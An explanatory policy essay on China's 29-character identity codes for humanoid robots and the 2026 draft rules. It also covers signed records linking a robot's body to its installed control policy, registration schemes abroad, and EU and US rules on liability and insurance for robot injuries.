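China already has a voluntary identity code for humanoid robots. A standards committee under the industry ministry launched it in May 2026, along with an online platform that stores the records. According to Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026), the first two of the code's 29 characters give the country, the next four the company, the next six the model and the last 17 the individual robot. Anyone can scan the code with a phone to see the maker, model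 and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026).

It is unclear how the code treats rebranded robots. Guangming Daily says the country characters show where the robot comes from, but *Humanoid robots in China's Hubei to get life-cycle tracing ID numbers* (Chen and Liu, 2026) says they show the brand's nationality. It is also unclear whether the company characters identify the factory or the brand. If they always identified the factory, an inspector could spot a rebranded robot in seconds, without searching radio filings as Iturbe did for drones.

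According to Xinhua, by June the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies, including all of Unitree's. China shipped about 14,400 humanoids in 2025 and built more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, so probably about half of its recent humanoids had codes. This estimate is rough because the dates and counting methods don't match.

The standard behind the code also requires anyone who replaces a key part to have authorization, then link the code to the robot again and retest it. However, an industry group wrote this standard, and companies adopt it by choice.

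In November the ministry published draft rules that would extend codes to every type of robot, including factory robots. CFi's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026) describes the process:

1. The maker applies for serial numbers on a central platform and receives complete codes.
2. Before a robot leaves the factory, the maker puts its code on it in three forms: one stored digitally, one that people can read and one that machines can read.
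3. Within 20 working days, the maker reports which codes it has used.
4. The platform cancels any of the previous year's codes that the maker hasn't reported by 31 January.

Comments on these rules closed on 5 December. The coding standard the rules refer to is voluntary, but according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026), it becomes binding in practice once a government rule requires companies to follow it.

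The draft handles older robots better than American Remote ID did. Makers would register the existing serial numbers of robots sold before the rules took effect, so owners wouldn't have to buy or attach anything. This works only if the maker is still in business and kept its records.

Forgery is a bigger weakness. A maker can normally request codes for up to three times its previous year's output, so a company that built 5,000 robots could obtain 15,000 codes. Fast-growing companies need spare codes, but a dishonest employee could sell them. A counterfeiter could also copy the code from a genuine robot, and a buyer who scanned the copy would see a real maker and model. The platform could catch some copies by flagging any code scanned in two distant cities within an hour, as long as people scan robots often enough.

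### Why a robot's code doesn't identify its policy

China's 29-character codes identify a robot's body, and none of the characters is set aside for the installed policy or owner. The November draft includes a section called "other codes", which could be used for either. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* says the system logs a robot's AI training history, and Chen and Liu report that the number in Hubei province covers a robot's "intelligence level", but the platform may hold such information in a separate record.

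| Scheme | Identifies the body? | Identifies the installed policy? | Identifies the owner or operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 29-character code | Yes | No | No |
| China's November draft | Yes | Not explicitly | No |
| Virginia's rules for delivery robots | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan's rules for delivery robots | Only through the operator's notice | No | Yes |

A robot's serial number stays the same when its owner installs a new policy, so two robots with consecutive numbers can behave completely differently. If a dangerous policy leaks, thousands of robots with unrelated serial numbers can run it, and a recall based on serial numbers would miss any whose numbers weren't listed.

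To link a body to its policy, the robot would have to make a new record whenever its software changed. A simple version is

R = (b, h, u, t), with the signature Sign(R; k).

Here b is the body's code, h is a hash of the policy and its settings, u is the account that installed them, t is the time and k is a secret key inside the robot's security chip. The hash has to cover the conversion rules and the speed and force limits as well as the weights. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the record can identify a policy of several gigabytes without containing any of it.

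Suppose a robot arm breaks a cook's wrist at 14:05. The identity code on the robot's body leads investigators to the maker and perhaps the shop. The linked record might show that the restaurant manager's account had installed a different policy at 13:50, which would point to the manager, or that nobody had changed anything since the maker's last update, which would point to the maker.

A hash identifies a file but doesn't reveal how the policy behaves. Even slight retraining changes the hash, so the record should also name the version the policy was trained from. A robot that learns continuously would need to save a version at set intervals, perhaps daily. If the model runs on a company's server, the company has to log which version answered each request, because the robot never holds the weights.

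Records also have to link the companies involved in a robot. Chen, Yuan and Li (2026), in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, note that one company may build the body, another supply the model and a third run the cloud service. An accident can have several causes at once, such as a model update that changes what the robot recognizes and an installer who removes a safety threshold. If the companies' version numbers, permissions and logs don't match, investigators may be unable to work out what happened. The lawyers recommend recording who can update the model, override safety limits and stop the robot. They also argue that whoever can override a limit should be responsible for approving and logging the change.

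An owner who replaces the robot's computer can stop all these records, just as they can defeat attestation. Linked records are therefore most useful after accidents and in disputes between companies that want to clear their names. They are weak evidence against someone who planned a crime, although a record that suddenly stops may be suspicious.

### An example with 100,000 robots

China expects to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026), so 100,000 robots is a realistic example. Suppose makers fit an ID to 40% of them at the factory, and the owners of the rest must add one themselves. Suppose also that these owners comply at 0.39%, the rate at which owners in Rupprecht Law's sample of farm drones had registered a separate Remote ID module.

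| Group | Robots | Share with an ID | Robots with an ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker fits the ID | 40,000 | 100% | 40,000 |
| Owner has to add it | 60,000 | 0.39% | 234 |
| Total | 100,000 | 40.2% | 40,234 |

The 40% is an assumption, and the drone rate may not transfer to robots. Most of those drone owners probably thought the manufacturer had dealt with Remote ID, and a module costs far more than a printed label. If adding an ID were free and took two minutes, many more owners might do it. At a rate of 10%, the total would rise to 46,000.

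Even then, the makers matter more. With the original figures, raising the makers' share by one percentage point adds about 996 robots with IDs, compared with 600 for the same increase in the owners' rate. Persuading three large companies is also easier than persuading 60,000 households. China's draft sensibly gives the job to makers, although a clone maker that ignores the rules would still ship robots without codes.

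### Registration in other countries

The United States, the EU, South Korea and Japan don't appear to have a national identity code for household humanoids like China's. Their closest rules mostly cover delivery robots on pavements, and often make the operator easier to identify than China's codes do.

Virginia passed the first American state law on delivery robots in 2017. The law requires a plate with the owner's name, contact details and a unique number, along with at least $100,000 of liability insurance. Since April 2023, Japan has required companies that run remotely operated delivery robots to notify the local public safety commission and display their notification number on the robot. South Korea opened its pavements to certified robots in November 2023 and requires operators to have insurance.

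These rules work because a delivery company wants permission to use the pavement every day. The company also has staff, customers and an address, and a police officer can see whether its robot has a plate. None of this applies when someone keeps a humanoid in their flat.

In 2017, the European Parliament called for an EU register of certain advanced robots. It also asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, with a registration number linking each robot to its fund. The Commission never set up such a register, and the serial markings the Machinery Regulation requires don't name a robot's user.

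### Who pays for an injury

Liability law requires whoever is responsible for an injury to compensate the victim. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, so liability can make robots safer even if no one reads their identity codes.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive treats software as a product, so a company that sells a robot's control policy can be liable for it separately from the company that built the body. Makers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control, or by their failure to supply a security update the robot needed.

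If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the maker's authorized representative. If neither exists, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable. A shop can also be liable if it does not name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to an online marketplace if an ordinary customer would think the marketplace itself was the seller.

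The victim of a clone stored in a German warehouse may therefore have a solvent company to sue, even if the maker has vanished. If the seller posts the clone directly from Shenzhen, the victim may have nobody to sue, because the directive excludes ordinary postal services.

Downloaded policies are another gap, because the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption probably protects a hobbyist who publishes a policy, but it is less certain to protect a company that publishes one to attract customers. A robot maker that builds a free policy into its product is liable for the result. A business that substantially modifies a robot and then supplies it to others can also count as its manufacturer. Ordinary negligence law usually decides whether a private owner has to pay.

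The directive also gives makers a selfish reason to keep the linked record described above. A maker can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, and a signed record of a policy change would be strong evidence. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and if a company refuses, the court may presume its product was defective. Others should also be able to read the record, because a maker with sole access could claim to have lost it when it would hurt the maker's case.

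In the United States, an online marketplace's liability for other sellers' defective products varies by state. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery, sold on its site by a Hong Kong company, that exploded and burned a customer. A year later the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not liable for a remote control whose battery a toddler swallowed, because Amazon had never owned the product. In both cases the outside seller had never appeared in court. Someone hurt by an anonymous seller's robot could therefore win compensation in California but get nothing in Texas.

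### What employers and insurers can require

Employers are easier to influence than households. British employers, for example, must normally carry at least £5 million of insurance against injuries to their staff. An insurer can refuse to cover uncertified robots and require the employer to report every new robot control policy before using it.

Insurance can also make a safety feature worth buying. Suppose a humanoid with a force limit injures someone once in every 10,000 robot-years, and an average claim costs €200,000. The expected cost of claims is €20 per robot per year. If a humanoid without the limit injures people five times as often, the expected cost is €100. A €240 force limiter would pay for itself in three years if premiums fell by the €80 difference.

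These figures are invented, and insurers don't yet have enough accidents involving humanoids to calculate real ones. Even with more accident data, insurers would struggle to use it without knowing which control policy each robot was running. An insurer that sees only the body's identity code might charge a careful restaurant and a reckless one the same premium because they own the same model.

Liability and insurance work on people who can be found and can pay. An online seller can close its shop before the first claim arrives. A person who plans to hurt someone won't buy a policy to cover it, and most insurers exclude deliberate harm anyway. A poor household may be easy to find but unable to pay for a serious injury.

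Compulsory insurance can help with the last problem. Germany requires it for all drones, including small ones flown for fun, and a similar rule for heavy or fast robots would protect neighbours and visitors. Governments could compensate victims of uninsured or unidentified robots through guarantee funds like those many countries have for car accidents. Such funds do little to deter offenders, since other people's premiums usually pay for them.

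### How urgently governments should act

Perlo and colleagues call for urgent action on embodied AI, including mandatory testing and certification and clearer rules on liability. If a highly autonomous surgical robot removed a healthy organ, for example, they say it might be hard to decide who should pay. They also want industry to write standards while slower laws and international agreements are still in progress. But they warn that new rules could make robots less safe if lawmakers ignore existing ones.

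Liu sees governance lag, in which rules come after the robots they cover, as the biggest risk of embodied AI. Remote ID's lookup system also came late, which supports this concern. Liu finds that China's standard system lacks regular reports on robots in use. A product code wouldn't replace those reports, because it records where a robot came from, and the owner can move or resell the robot without telling anyone.

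The case for acting early is strongest for measures such as identity codes and secure chips, which cost little to add at the factory but would be very hard to add to a million robots already in people's homes. A compulsory register of private owners is less urgent, because governments could create it later, once they know whether police and investigators would use it.

Privacy is a serious objection to such registers. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a drone-racing company's privacy challenge to Remote ID, reasoning that people who fly drones outdoors generally can't expect the location to be private. That reasoning applies poorly to a robot that helps someone bathe. Hubei's platform is designed to show joint wear, battery status and accuracy at any time. A stranger with access to such data might work out when a family is at home or how much care a disabled person needs.

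A tracing system can work without exposing so much information. The code could be readable only at close range, and a separate office could keep owners' names and release them only under a court order. The software record could stay on the robot until an accident happens. Chen, Yuan and Li similarly advise companies to keep only the logs they need to reconstruct an event. These limits would slow the search for a suspect but would also make the database less useful to a burglar or an abusive official.

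Hobbyists and researchers have a different complaint. Someone who builds a Berkeley humanoid has no company code and no output from the previous year to base an application on. Under China's humanoid standard, a laboratory that replaces joints every week could spend much of its time on authorization and retesting. If it also tested 20 versions of a policy each working day, it would produce about 5,000 software records a year, and people would read few of them.

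Regulators could exempt robots that stay in a closed laboratory and let home builders get a free identity code online. They could require laboratories and home builders to register a robot before using it around the public, at least if it is heavy or fast enough to injure someone. Some people would falsely claim the exemption, but a person willing to lie about a robot could also remove its label.
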